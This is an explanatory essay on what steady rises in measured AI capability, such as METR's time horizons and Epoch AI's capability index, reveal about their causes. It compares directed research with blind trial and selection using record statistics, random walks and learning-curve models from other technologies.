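# What steady rises in measured AI capability show about their causes

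## What is measured, and what a steady rise could mean

A capability trend is the change over time in a score meant to measure what AI systems can do. The most cited trends come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field. Both have found that the best scores rise along nearly straight lines when plotted on suitable axes. METR's line goes back to 2019. Forecasters extend such lines to estimate when AI systems will do weeks or months of skilled work unaided.

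These charts show that scores went up and roughly how fast. It is much less clear what they show about why scores rose or whether they will keep rising. Those are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. The rise could stop even if researchers know what they are doing, or continue even if they have been lucky, for reasons that depend on how the scores come about.

### Timing tasks on people

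The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the measure. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Their times set the lengths of most of the 170 tasks, and the researchers estimated the lengths of 21 others. One task, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes people about three seconds. Another, speeding up a Python tool that tests trading strategies on past data, takes eight hours.

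AI agents then tried the same tasks, about eight times each, and the team marked every run as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer. To describe the fall, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls around that horizon. When t equals h, the difference is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. With natural logarithms, and β set to 1 for simplicity, the formula becomes h / (h + t). An agent with a one-hour horizon then has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one. Real agents are close to this, with measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their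 50% horizons.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against two misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

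The last step plots each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. In between, the horizon doubled about every seven months. The March 2025 version of the paper put the doubling time at 212 days, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) repeats that figure. The revised version gives 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to suit AI raises every model's horizon together. Later estimates give faster growth but are much noisier, and METR now treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks.

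### Putting many tests on one scale

An ordinary benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score, is useful only for a short time. Weak models all score close to 0% and strong ones close to 100%, so, as Epoch AI points out, the benchmark separates models only while their scores are in the middle. Models don't stay in that range for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one scale of model ability.

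The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who borrowed the idea from educational testing, where students who sat different exams still need comparable marks. Each model gets one number for ability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score changes as ability moves away from that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. To go from an expected 20% to an expected 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together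 best reproduce all the recorded scores. If enough models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, models that took only one of the two can still be placed on the same scale.

The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the method didn't force the roughly straight line that Ho and colleagues saw when they plotted the best models against time.

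Whether a steady rise looks straight depends on the scale. The time horizon makes a straight line only on a logarithmic axis, where a straight line means exponential growth, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The ECI makes one on an ordinary axis. The two are compatible because, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. A steady climb in the ECI therefore corresponds to steady doublings of the time horizon. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither axis has equal steps of ability, because nobody has shown that points of AI capability are all the same size, as a thermometer's degrees are. If Lewis is right, a straight line and a gently bending one may describe the same progress on different scales, and straightness is weak evidence about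 causes. The objection affects the order of models less than the spacing between them.

### Only the record holders count

Ho and colleagues used only models that were the best available when released, and METR also concentrates on the frontier. When METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons on a larger set of tasks, it covered 14 of 33 models and skipped some of the others because they had been too far behind at release to affect the trend. The usual chart therefore shows a running maximum, the best score achieved up to each date.

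There is a good reason for this. The charts are supposed to show what AI can do at all, and many releases aim at something else, such as a low price. Epoch AI's data for the spring of 2026 give a feel for how much drops out. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 161.7 on April 23, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 edged past it with 162.5 on June 9. Ten other models came out between those dates, with scores from 142.5 to 157.7, and none of them moves the line. (The 90% intervals around the two record scores are each about six points wide, so even the order of the two is uncertain.)

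A running maximum cannot fall, because it leaves out any model that scores below the previous best. A year of disappointing models would appear on it as a flat stretch.

### What could push the scores up

Every current large model is trained by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly measures a network's error, works out which small change to each of its internal numbers would reduce that error, and makes those changes. This is optimisation, so it clearly steers improvement within a single training run. The dispute is about the step from one model to the next, and on what grounds somebody, or something, chose the new data, the larger network and the different training exercises.

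Directed search means choosing what to try based on a goal and what has been learned so far. Undirected search means trying variations without foresight and keeping those that score better. Suppose a company's agents keep repeating commands that have just failed. Engineers who notice the habit in the logs and build exercises to correct it are doing directed search. Engineers who train forty variants with randomly altered settings and release the top scorer are doing undirected search, even though gradient descent was used to train every variant. Kwa and colleagues observed this habit when they sorted samples of failed runs. Repeated failed actions accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model and only 2 of 32 by the later o1. These counts establish that something improved, but not whether anyone was aiming at it. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes the same complaint about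 METR's chart as a whole, and suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools added to the models, such as code interpreters, and less from the models' size.

One possible cause is research aimed at improving capability in general. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker connects this mainly with pre-training, the long opening stage in which a model learns from a huge, fairly unselected body of data. In Becker's rough picture, better pre-training improves performance in every field at once.

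A steady rise could also come from research aimed at the tested skills. Becker connects this with post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model on particular kinds of problem. AI companies have a motive to do this, because they have competed to beat one another's time-horizon scores, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. They also have the means, since any task a computer can grade automatically can also be used for training, a difficulty that METR (2026) raises about its own tasks. This needn't involve cheating, because a model trained on self-contained, checkable programming problems does get better at them. But a chart built from such problems then overstates how much the model improved at everything else. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this kind of gap between benchmarks and real work is already large and growing.

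AI systems may also be doing part of the research. By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because its model Claude wrote much of it. The company adds that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. In November 2026 METR attributed most of a recent speed-up in the progress of Anthropic's models to AI, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Unlike the other candidate explanations, this one concerns who does the searching. An AI assistant can help a researcher test a carefully considered idea or quickly try many ill-considered ones.

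The remaining explanation is undirected search with selection, in which many people try many things, most of them fail, and the chart records those that work. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described current AI research as looking a lot like rapid trial of random engineering changes, and expressed doubt that such blind iteration would lead to human-level AI any time soon. A commenter replied that "random" tinkering had taken machines from being unable to talk to writing computer programs in about five years, and that anyone who expected it to stop working now bore the burden of proof. The writer has since added a note to the post that says "It looks like I was wrong!"

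Both of them were working with much the same account of the cause, and they drew opposite forecasts from it.

Growth in computing power is compatible with all these candidate causes, since it can support one large, carefully planned training run as readily as forty random ones. Several causes can also operate together. A company that tries changes at random and keeps whatever raises a benchmark score will end up with models that suit the benchmark, even if nobody planned it. It is probably a mistake to look for a single true cause rather than ask how much each one contributed.

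### Extending a line without explaining it

Extrapolation predicts future values by extending a past pattern, without explaining what caused it, so it does not compete with anything on the list above. Kwa and colleagues estimated when the time horizon would reach a working month, which they defined as 167 hours. That is 91 times o3's 110 minutes, or about six and a half doublings. At 207 days per doubling, this would take 3.7 years from April 2025, reaching a month at the end of 2028. (Since o3 was above the fitted line, the line itself reaches a month somewhat later, and the paper's central estimate is mid-2029.) The calculation uses no information about researchers, budgets or AI assistants, so someone who credits the trend to brilliant planning and someone who credits it to luck on a large scale would get the same date.

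Becker's account of how people come to trust such lines doesn't involve causes either. They start out suspicious, make their own forecasts, and find that the lines are more accurate. This track record is a reasonable argument for trusting the lines.

A forecaster who extends the trend line makes one limited causal assumption, that whatever has produced the rise will keep producing it at the same rate. Part of the past rise came from exponential growth in computing power, so the forecaster is assuming that this growth will continue or that something else will make up for it. As long as inputs and incentives keep changing as they have been, the forecaster doesn't need to model the causes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their own projection doesn't account for the trend's drivers and could fail if one of them slows down.

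Becker and two co-authors built a model in which all improvement in methods ultimately depends on computing power. In that model, slower growth in computing power substantially delays future milestones. The delays are shorter if some improvement in methods needs no extra computing power, or if AI labour fills the gap, but the historical trend line is the same in every case.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is a second example. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that the time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the budgets themselves. The forecast depends on the premise that reinforcement learning caused the faster growth. Becker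 doubts this and gives more weight to the growing resemblance between METR's tasks and the tasks that companies train on, and to luck, since there are only about twenty data points. Epoch AI adds that developers made several changes to how they train and run their models within the same few months, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one change.

Companies have concentrated on software engineering and AI research because, in Becker's view, the returns to effort are highest there, but they could turn to other fields if incentives change. If targeted effort has made METR's trend line steeper, that shift would flatten the line even if AI as a whole kept improving at the same rate. A forecaster who attributed the gains to general research might then wrongly conclude that progress had stalled.

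### How far a rise can favour one cause

A rise in scores is evidence for one explanation over another only to the extent that the rise is more likely under that explanation. The strength of this evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the rise under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a steady rise has a probability of 0.9 if directed search drives progress from model to model, and 0.6 if undirected search does. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. A reader who starts undecided can picture 100 possible worlds, 50 of each kind. A steady rise occurs in 45 of the directed worlds and 30 of the undirected ones, so 45 of the 75 worlds with a rise, or 60%, are directed. That reader should therefore move only from 50% to 60% for directed search. A reader who starts at 20% should move to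 about 27%.

The steady rise is only weak evidence for directed search, because the rival theory predicts it almost as strongly. Looking only at the 0.9 probability of a steady rise under directed search makes the evidence seem stronger than it is.

The line on the charts never falls because it is a running maximum. A line that never falls therefore has a probability of 1 under every explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and, by the same rule, the odds do not change.

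A second chart adds little evidence, because the time horizon and the ECI are far from independent. If they were independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.5, the undecided reader could multiply the two ratios and arrive at 69%. But they cover many of the same models, and Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Anyone who has seen one line rise should therefore expect the other to rise too, whatever the cause.

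Observations are much more informative when their probability differs between the explanations. Scores on tests that no developer had trained for would be likely to rise if research had improved capability in general, and much less likely to rise if it had aimed at the familiar tests. If those probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, a reader who had considered the two causes equally likely would, after seeing such a rise, give general improvement a probability of 80%.

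The example's comparison of directed and undirected search depends on the 0.6, which was made up. If it had been 0.1, the undecided reader would have finished at 90%, and if it had been 0.9, they would have stayed at 50%. Probability theory can at least begin to answer how often trial without foresight, followed by selection, would produce such a steady climb.

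## What chance and selection can produce

When researchers try things without understanding why any of them work, the progress of their best score depends on where each attempt starts. If every attempt starts from scratch, the best score jumps at first and then hardly moves, but if each one builds on the best result so far, the score can keep climbing for a long time. Statisticians call simple chance processes like these null models and use them as a baseline for judging whether the data need any further explanation.

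### Starting from scratch every time

Imagine a company that trains a model with randomly chosen settings, writes down its score, throws the model away and begins again. Each score is then an independent draw from the same fixed distribution. A draw is a record if it beats every earlier one. Among the first n draws, each is as likely as any other to be the highest, so the nth draw is a record with probability 1/n. A set of lecture notes, *Extremes and Records* (2019), adds up these probabilities to get the average number of records in N draws:

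1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The sum comes to 5.2 records in 100 draws, 7.5 in 1,000 and 9.8 in 10,000, so ten times as many draws adds about 2.3 records. The shape of the distribution doesn't affect these numbers, as Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr point out in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017), because only the order of the scores matters.

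The waits between records grow quickly, as Erdil and Sevilla (2023) illustrate in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. A record in the top 10% of the distribution takes about ten draws to beat. The score that beats it will typically be around the top 5%, which takes about 20 draws to beat. In the long run, the wait multiplies by about 2.7 from one record to the next, so after ten more records it is about 22,000 times longer. According to Godrèche and colleagues, the longest-standing record lasts, on average, for about 62% of the whole run.

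A chart made this way would rise steeply and then lie almost flat. The AI charts look nothing like that.

### More attempts every year

The flat stretch depends on a constant rate of attempts. Computing power for AI has grown exponentially, and the number of things researchers can try has presumably grown with it.

Suppose scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that the probability of a score above x is e^(−x). Out of N attempts, about N × e^(−x) will score above x. That number drops to one at x = ln N, so the best score should be near ln N. (Its exact average is close to ln N + 0.58.) Doubling N adds about ln 2, or 0.69, to the expected best score, whether N goes from ten to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. If N doubles every year, the best score rises by about 0.69 a year on average. Plotted against time, the expected best score is close to a straight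 line, even though nobody has learned how to make a better attempt.

The result depends on how quickly high scores become rare. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of ten attempts is on average 1.54 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean. The best of 100 is 2.51 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. Going from ten attempts to 100 therefore adds 0.97, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73, so when attempts grow exponentially, the best score rises more and more slowly.

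The same reasoning applies to the time horizon, which rose 3,300-fold, or by nearly twelve doublings, in the six years between GPT-2 and o3. If each doubling of the horizon halves the share of random attempts that reach it, twice as many attempts typically give twice the horizon. Blind trial could then explain the whole rise if the number of attempts had also grown 3,300-fold in those six years, which is conceivable. But if each doubling of the horizon cut the share to a tenth, the number of attempts would have had to grow about 500-billion-fold.

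The economist Charles Jones treats inventions as combinations of known ingredients. N ingredients can form 2^N combinations, so the supply of things to try grows exponentially with N, and records can arrive at a steady pace. Erdil and Sevilla object to explanations of this kind because a modeller who may choose both the tail of the distribution and the rate of attempts can fit any series that never falls, so a good fit is no evidence for the model. Their objection seems right as long as nobody measures either quantity. It would be much weaker if a company published the scores of all its training runs, including failures, because both quantities could then be estimated without using the trend line.

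### Luck in the measurement

Even models of identical ability get different scores, because a test contains a limited number of questions and a model's answers vary from run to run. If these errors follow a normal distribution, the highest scorer among ten equally good models will on average score about 1.54 standard deviations above its true ability. A developer can therefore raise its score on a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, by entering several private variants and publishing only the highest-scoring one, without improving its models.

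The 90% intervals around the two record scores in the spring of 2026 are each about six ECI points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The bonus would then make the best of ten equal models score 2.8 points too high. That is somewhat more than half a doubling of the time horizon, at the conversion rate Epoch AI gave when the index launched. If companies released 100 equal models one after another, the chart would show about five "records" and a total rise of about 4.6 points.

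This much noise can decide which of two close rivals holds the record, but it is too small to explain the best score's rise from about 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5. Noise also adds a roughly constant amount to the best score unless the number of candidates grows, so it raises the whole trend line more than it changes the slope.

Benchmarks can also underestimate capability when a single model is run once, because different models get different questions right and a second attempt often helps. *The Capability Frontier*, a study of 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, corrects for this and for the overestimate that comes from taking the maximum of several noisy results. After both corrections, the best combination of models at a given cost made 82% fewer errors than the top single model.

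### A walk with no direction

Throwing everything away after each attempt is an odd way to do research. In a random walk, each value starts from the one before:

new score = old score + random step

Drift is the average change per step. In a random walk without drift, that average is zero, so the expected score after any number of steps equals the starting score.

The running maximum of a random walk rises even when the walk has no drift. Godrèche and colleagues give the average number of records in N steps as about 1.13 × √N, which is 11 records in 100 steps, twice as many as from independent draws. Records also come in bursts. Just after a record, the walk is at its highest point so far, so any upward step sets another. *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017) puts the probability of a second record immediately after the first at one half. With normally distributed steps, the running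 maximum after 100 steps is on average between seven and eight standard deviations of a single step above the start. Someone who saw only the records would see a substantial climb, although the process has no upward trend. The climb slows over time, and doubling its height takes about four times as many steps.

A simple test for drift compares the average step with the scatter of the steps:

t = m × √n / s

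The test statistic is t = m√n/s, where m is the average step, s is the standard deviation of the steps, and n is their number. Without drift, t falls between about −2 and 2 in 95% of cases. If scores rise by an average of one point per step, with a standard deviation of four, t is 1.25 after 25 steps, which is well within that range, and 2.5 after 100 steps, which is outside it. The test can therefore miss real drift in a short series.

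The test needs every step, including the falls. It is worthless on a running maximum, because the steps are never negative and their average has to be positive. The usual charts of the AI frontier are running maxima, so they can't be used for it. A fair version would take successive models from one developer, whether or not they set records. The choice of series can also bias the test, because people tend to test a series after noticing that it rises. Mix recounts in *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation* (2022) that palaeontologists who faced this problem proposed comparing the rise with the furthest point a random walk without drift would be expected to reach.

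A series that passes the test has drift, but undirected search also produces drift once somebody selects among the results. Suppose random changes raise or lower a score by one point with equal probability. The average gain is zero if an engineer keeps every change, but half a point per trial if the engineer keeps only the improvements, even with no idea why any of them worked. Palaeontologists have used the driftless walk as a baseline since the 1970s, and when a series departs from it they usually suspect natural selection, which has no foresight. Mix warns that even this goes too far, because a trend that a random walk can't explain is evidence of some directional cause but doesn't identify which one.

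### Spreading up from a floor

Everything so far follows one series of scores, but an industry produces many models at once, and the best of them can improve just because models become more varied. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould illustrated this effect with a drunkard who staggers at random beside a wall. He can't pass through the wall, so he tends to end up further from it. Early life was about as simple as life can be, so random change could only spread towards greater complexity, and the most complex organism of each age would tend to be more complex than that of the age before.

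McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, treats trends in the maximum separately from trends in the average, and notes that complexity can increase "passively" even if it brings no general advantage. In a passive trend, variety spreads away from a boundary, while a driven trend pushes most lineages the same way. According to *Approaches to Macroevolution*, Gould also showed that a passive trend can appear without a boundary if observers watch only the leading edge of a spreading group. Charts of the AI frontier likewise track only the leading edge.

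One test is to look at the minimum. If the simplest members of the group also become more complex, the trend is probably driven. If they stay where they were while the top pulls away, it is probably passive. Another test compares ancestors with their descendants, since a passive trend away from the wall should contain as many decreases as increases. Moya, Oliver and colleagues (2020), in *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria*, ran both tests, among others, on 91 bacterial genomes. By one measure of how varied a genome's composition is, 36 descendants scored higher than their ancestor and only two lower. By a closely related measure it was 15 against 15. The same bacteria can thus show a driven trend or no trend at all, depending on the measure. (The test can certainly rule out the drunkard. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological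 complexity* rejected a random walk as the explanation of how the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives became more complex.)

For AI, the minimum seems to have risen. The weakest of the ten models that came out between the two record holders in the spring of 2026 scored 142.5 on the ECI, about 12 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024. This counts against a purely passive trend, though less strongly than a rising minimum among fossils would, because the minimum for AI partly depends on which models people choose to release and test. Companies don't release models that nobody would use, and evaluators skip many weak ones.

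"Driven" is also a weaker word than "directed". Moya and colleagues attribute their driven trends to natural selection, which they hadn't tested for directly. In AI, one company may find an improvement by luck, and others then copy it. All their models get better, including the cheap ones, so the minimum rises even though no one foresaw the improvement.

### Records in nine fields

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) is the largest comparison of real records with these baselines. It covers 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks from nine sources, including superconducting materials, protein structures, programming contests, Formula 1 lap times and laboratory experiments in which volunteers improved a wheel. About 85% of the solutions were entries in competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website. The AI data, less than 0.2% of the total, came from Papers with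 Code, a website that gathered benchmark results, and covered 10,439 algorithms on 385 tasks.

For each task, Yin and Wang ordered the attempts and marked those that set a record. In all nine sources, the number of records grew faster than ln n, as it would with independent draws, but slower than n, as it would if every attempt had the same chance of success. The records came in bursts separated by long waits. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take, whereas under independent draws the time since the last record makes no difference. Similar tasks also ended up with very different totals. Under independent draws, the variance of the number of records (the square of its standard deviation) would stay below the average number, but in the data it grew roughly with the square of the average. Early luck, good or bad, tended to last, which makes it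 risky to extrapolate from the record count of a single benchmark.

Independent draws had also fit the data poorly in earlier comparisons. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017), a 72-hour project by fifteen researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, gathered 171 series with 5,278 records, from athletics and video games to computing power and giant pumpkins. Independent draws matched almost none of the series. Sprinters, for instance, broke or equalled the men's 100-metre record in every year from 2005 to 2009. Erdil and Sevilla examined 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021. The waits between records stayed about the same or grew slowly, whereas independent draws at a constant rate would have made each wait 2.7 times as long as the one before. Erdil and Sevilla considered the mismatch too plain to need a statistical test.

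A model with a growing number of draws fit the Santa Fe data somewhat better. If a population of competitors grows exponentially while its abilities stay the same, the waits between records should eventually follow an exponential distribution. Berdahl and colleagues couldn't reject this pattern in about two-thirds of their series. But the series averaged only about 31 records each, too few for a demanding test, and the fits implied growth rates of at most 0.8%. The group concluded that population growth alone couldn't explain the records.

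Yin and Wang's method is a better test because it counts attempts instead of days. If attempts were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the nth attempt would have a 1/n chance of being a record, and the number of records would follow ln n however fast attempts accumulated. The number of records didn't follow ln n, so a growing number of attempts can't by itself explain these records.

Selection could still raise scores, because a Kaggle entry or a published algorithm may be the best of many private tries. If the number of tries behind each entry grows over the years, later entries come from a better distribution of scores without any improvement in methods. Papers with Code is especially prone to this, since researchers seldom publish a method that scores badly.

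### Blind refinement fits too

Yin and Wang then built a model that reproduces all their patterns. In the model, a solution has very many components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its overall score is a weighted sum of these. An attempt can be a radical reset, in which every component gets a new random score, or an incremental refinement, in which the searcher starts from the best solution so far and draws a new random score for only one component. The searcher keeps the new score and moves on to the next component if the score is higher, and tries the same component again if it is lower.

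A component that starts at 0.5 takes two tries on average to improve, and one that starts at 0.9 takes ten. Several easy components in a row produce a burst of records. Sooner or later the searcher reaches a component at 0.99, which takes about 100 tries, and the chart goes flat. These rare hard components take up so much of the effort that the number of records grows in proportion to n / ln n. Leaving aside constant factors, that is about 145 records in 1,000 attempts, compared with 7.5 for independent draws. Any mixture of resets and refinements produces growth of this shape, but resets alone are equivalent to independent draws.

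In the model, a "radical innovation" is just a larger random change and requires no insight. The refinements are random too. The searcher only remembers the best solution and keeps improvements, so it goes on trying to improve the component at 0.99, while a researcher with any foresight would work on a weaker one.

The model assumes that the supply of components never runs out and that improving one never damages another. Both assumptions make blind search easier than it probably is in AI research. A change to the training data that improves an AI system's programming may well make its prose worse. If many changes interfere in this way, most blind refinements fail, and knowing which to try becomes more valuable.

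Yin and Wang also tested whether progress is faster when everyone can see the current best solution, as it should be if progress comes from refining that solution. Some of the programming contests kept entries secret for the first two days and then opened them. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases of the same length. This is good evidence that building on earlier work matters, but it does little to distinguish directed from undirected search, because contestants who improved the best program by understanding it would also benefit from seeing it.

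A random walk without drift also fits some of the patterns. Its record count grows with √n, which also lies between ln n and n, and its records come in bursts, with large differences between runs. It is a poorer match because the waits between records follow a different curve from the one Yin and Wang found. Even so, a record count between ln n and n doesn't establish that attempts were getting better. The typical score is better evidence of improvement. It rose over time in the examples Yin and Wang plotted, although poor solutions kept appearing until the end.

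The data therefore rule out independent draws from a fixed distribution, at least among the attempts that people listed. They don't rule out undirected search, because undirected search that builds on the current best result would be expected to produce the same records. The likelihood ratio for directed search depends on which kind of undirected search it is compared with. A long, steady rise has a probability close to zero if undirected search starts from scratch each time, which would make the rise strong evidence that researchers knew what they were doing. The probability is much higher, and the evidence weaker, if undirected search builds on the current best.

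### From attempts to dates

A count of records is useful because it depends only on which score is higher, so it comes out the same on any scale. The dispute over whether points of AI capability are all the same size therefore doesn't affect it. For the same reason, the count doesn't show how large the improvements were. A benchmark on which every record adds ten points can have the same count as one on which each record adds half as much as the last.

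Erdil and Sevilla measured the size of each improvement by converting error rates to log-odds, a scale on which going from 50% to 73% correct counts as much as going from 73% to 88%. On a typical benchmark, the size of the tth improvement was roughly proportional to t^(−0.57), which makes the tenth improvement about a quarter as large as the first. If that pattern continued, doubling the total gain would take about five times as many improvements. However, they estimated that about one improvement in fifty would be ten times larger than recent ones. No benchmark in their data had more than 13 improvements, so they couldn't tell whether the decline followed this formula or a similar one. This tendency for gains to shrink on a single ageing test is compatible with a steady trend on a scale such as the ECI, which keeps adding new and harder tests.

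Berdahl and colleagues also found changes in performance that records don't show. The course record of the New York City Marathon fell by 15% in its first five years and by about another 5% in the next forty. Over those forty years, the times of the top hundred finishers first bunched together and then spread out again.

The relation between records and attempts also doesn't determine the pace in calendar time. Suppose the number of records after n attempts is exactly n / ln n. At a constant 100 attempts a year, there would be 22 records after one year and 145 after ten, close to a straight line with a slight downward bend. If the total number of attempts instead grew tenfold every year, from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, the count would go from 22 to 145 to 1,086 in three years, though the search would be just as blind. A forecast would require knowing how many attempts are made each year and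 how much a typical success adds, but public leaderboards leave out most of the failed training runs.

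## Search and steady progress in other technologies

Many older technologies have fuller records than AI does. Economists can follow the cost of aircraft, chemicals, solar panels and computer chips over decades, and for some of these they also know how much companies produced or spent on research. The most famous pattern in the records dates from 1936, when Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The 200th aeroplane cost about 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th about 80% as much as the 200th. This is a power law:

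cost ∝ n^(−α)

Here n is the number built so far, and α sets how quickly the cost falls. With α = 0.32, doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), which is 0.80.

A search in which nobody learns anything can produce the same curve as workers and engineers learning from experience, though many of them no doubt did learn.

### Keeping the cheapest of n tries

In *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, Muth (1986) explained the power law by random search through a fixed set of possible methods. For example, a factory might try production methods at random and always use the cheapest one found so far. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then on average the first method costs 1/2, the cheapest of three costs 1/4, and the cheapest of n costs 1/(n + 1). When n is large, doubling the number of tries roughly halves the average cost.

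Records are as rare here as in any search from scratch, and ten times as many tries bring only about 2.3 more records. But in the long run each record divides the cost by about 2.7, so 2.3 records divide it by ten. A plot of cost against number of tries is therefore a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

The slope depends on how scarce cheap methods are. Suppose the share of methods that cost less than c is proportional to c^γ, so a higher γ makes very cheap methods rarer. The lowest cost among n methods then falls as n^(−1/γ). With γ = 3, each doubling of n multiplies that cost by 0.79, close to Wright's figure. Muth's theory also allows for slow starts, irregular gains and an eventual end to improvement, which appear in real cost records but not in a plain power law.

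### Parts that depend on one another

An aeroplane has many parts, and a change to one usually affects others. Auerswald and three co-authors built a model of this in 2000, but they could only simulate it. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) simplified it enough to solve in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. In their version, changing one component changes the costs of d components, including its own. A component might be the step "move a box across a room", which a factory could do with a forklift or a conveyor belt. Each attempt picks a component at random and draws new random costs for those d components. The factory keeps the change only if their total cost falls.

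Suppose γ is 1 and all the costs have already halved. If d is 1, a new draw has half its former chance of being an improvement. If d is 3, three draws have to come out low together, so the chance is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or an eighth of what it was. In general, after t attempts,

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

If γ is still 1, cutting the cost tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts when components are independent, 1,000 times as many when d is 3, and a million times as many when d is 6. The 20% fall per doubling appears whenever γ × d is about 3.

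In real designs some components have far more connections than others. McNerney and colleagues found that the component that is hardest to improve eventually determines how fast the whole product improves. If several components are equally hard, the luck involved in improving each one averages out and the total cost falls smoothly. If one is much harder than the rest, the cost stays flat for long periods between sudden large drops. The search is equally blind in both cases, so the smoothness of a trend is better evidence about how a product is put together than about whether its designers knew what they were doing.

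McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better than random trial, and they note that γ depends partly on how good inventors are at finding improvements. Better inventors would therefore make the line steeper, but it would still be straight. Because the slope depends only on the product of γ and d, the cost record alone can't show whether skilled inventors were working on a complex design or less skilled ones on a simple design.

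### From attempts to years

A power law in the number of attempts does not by itself produce steady progress over time. Suppose a factory makes 100 attempts every year and α is 1/3. The cost falls by 54% between the end of year one and the end of year ten, as total attempts rise from 100 to 1,000. The next 54% fall takes until year 100, and the one after that until year 1,000. If the total number of attempts doubles every year instead, the cost falls by about 20% a year for as long as the doubling lasts. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that a power law in production and an exponential trend over time can both hold if cumulative production grows exponentially.

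*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) describes the same problem in data for the whole American economy. Research employment had grown sixfold in four decades, while the number of patents and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In Kortum's explanation, researchers draw new techniques from a distribution that never improves. The better the existing techniques are, the more draws it takes to beat them, so a growing number of researchers produces only a steady flow of patents.

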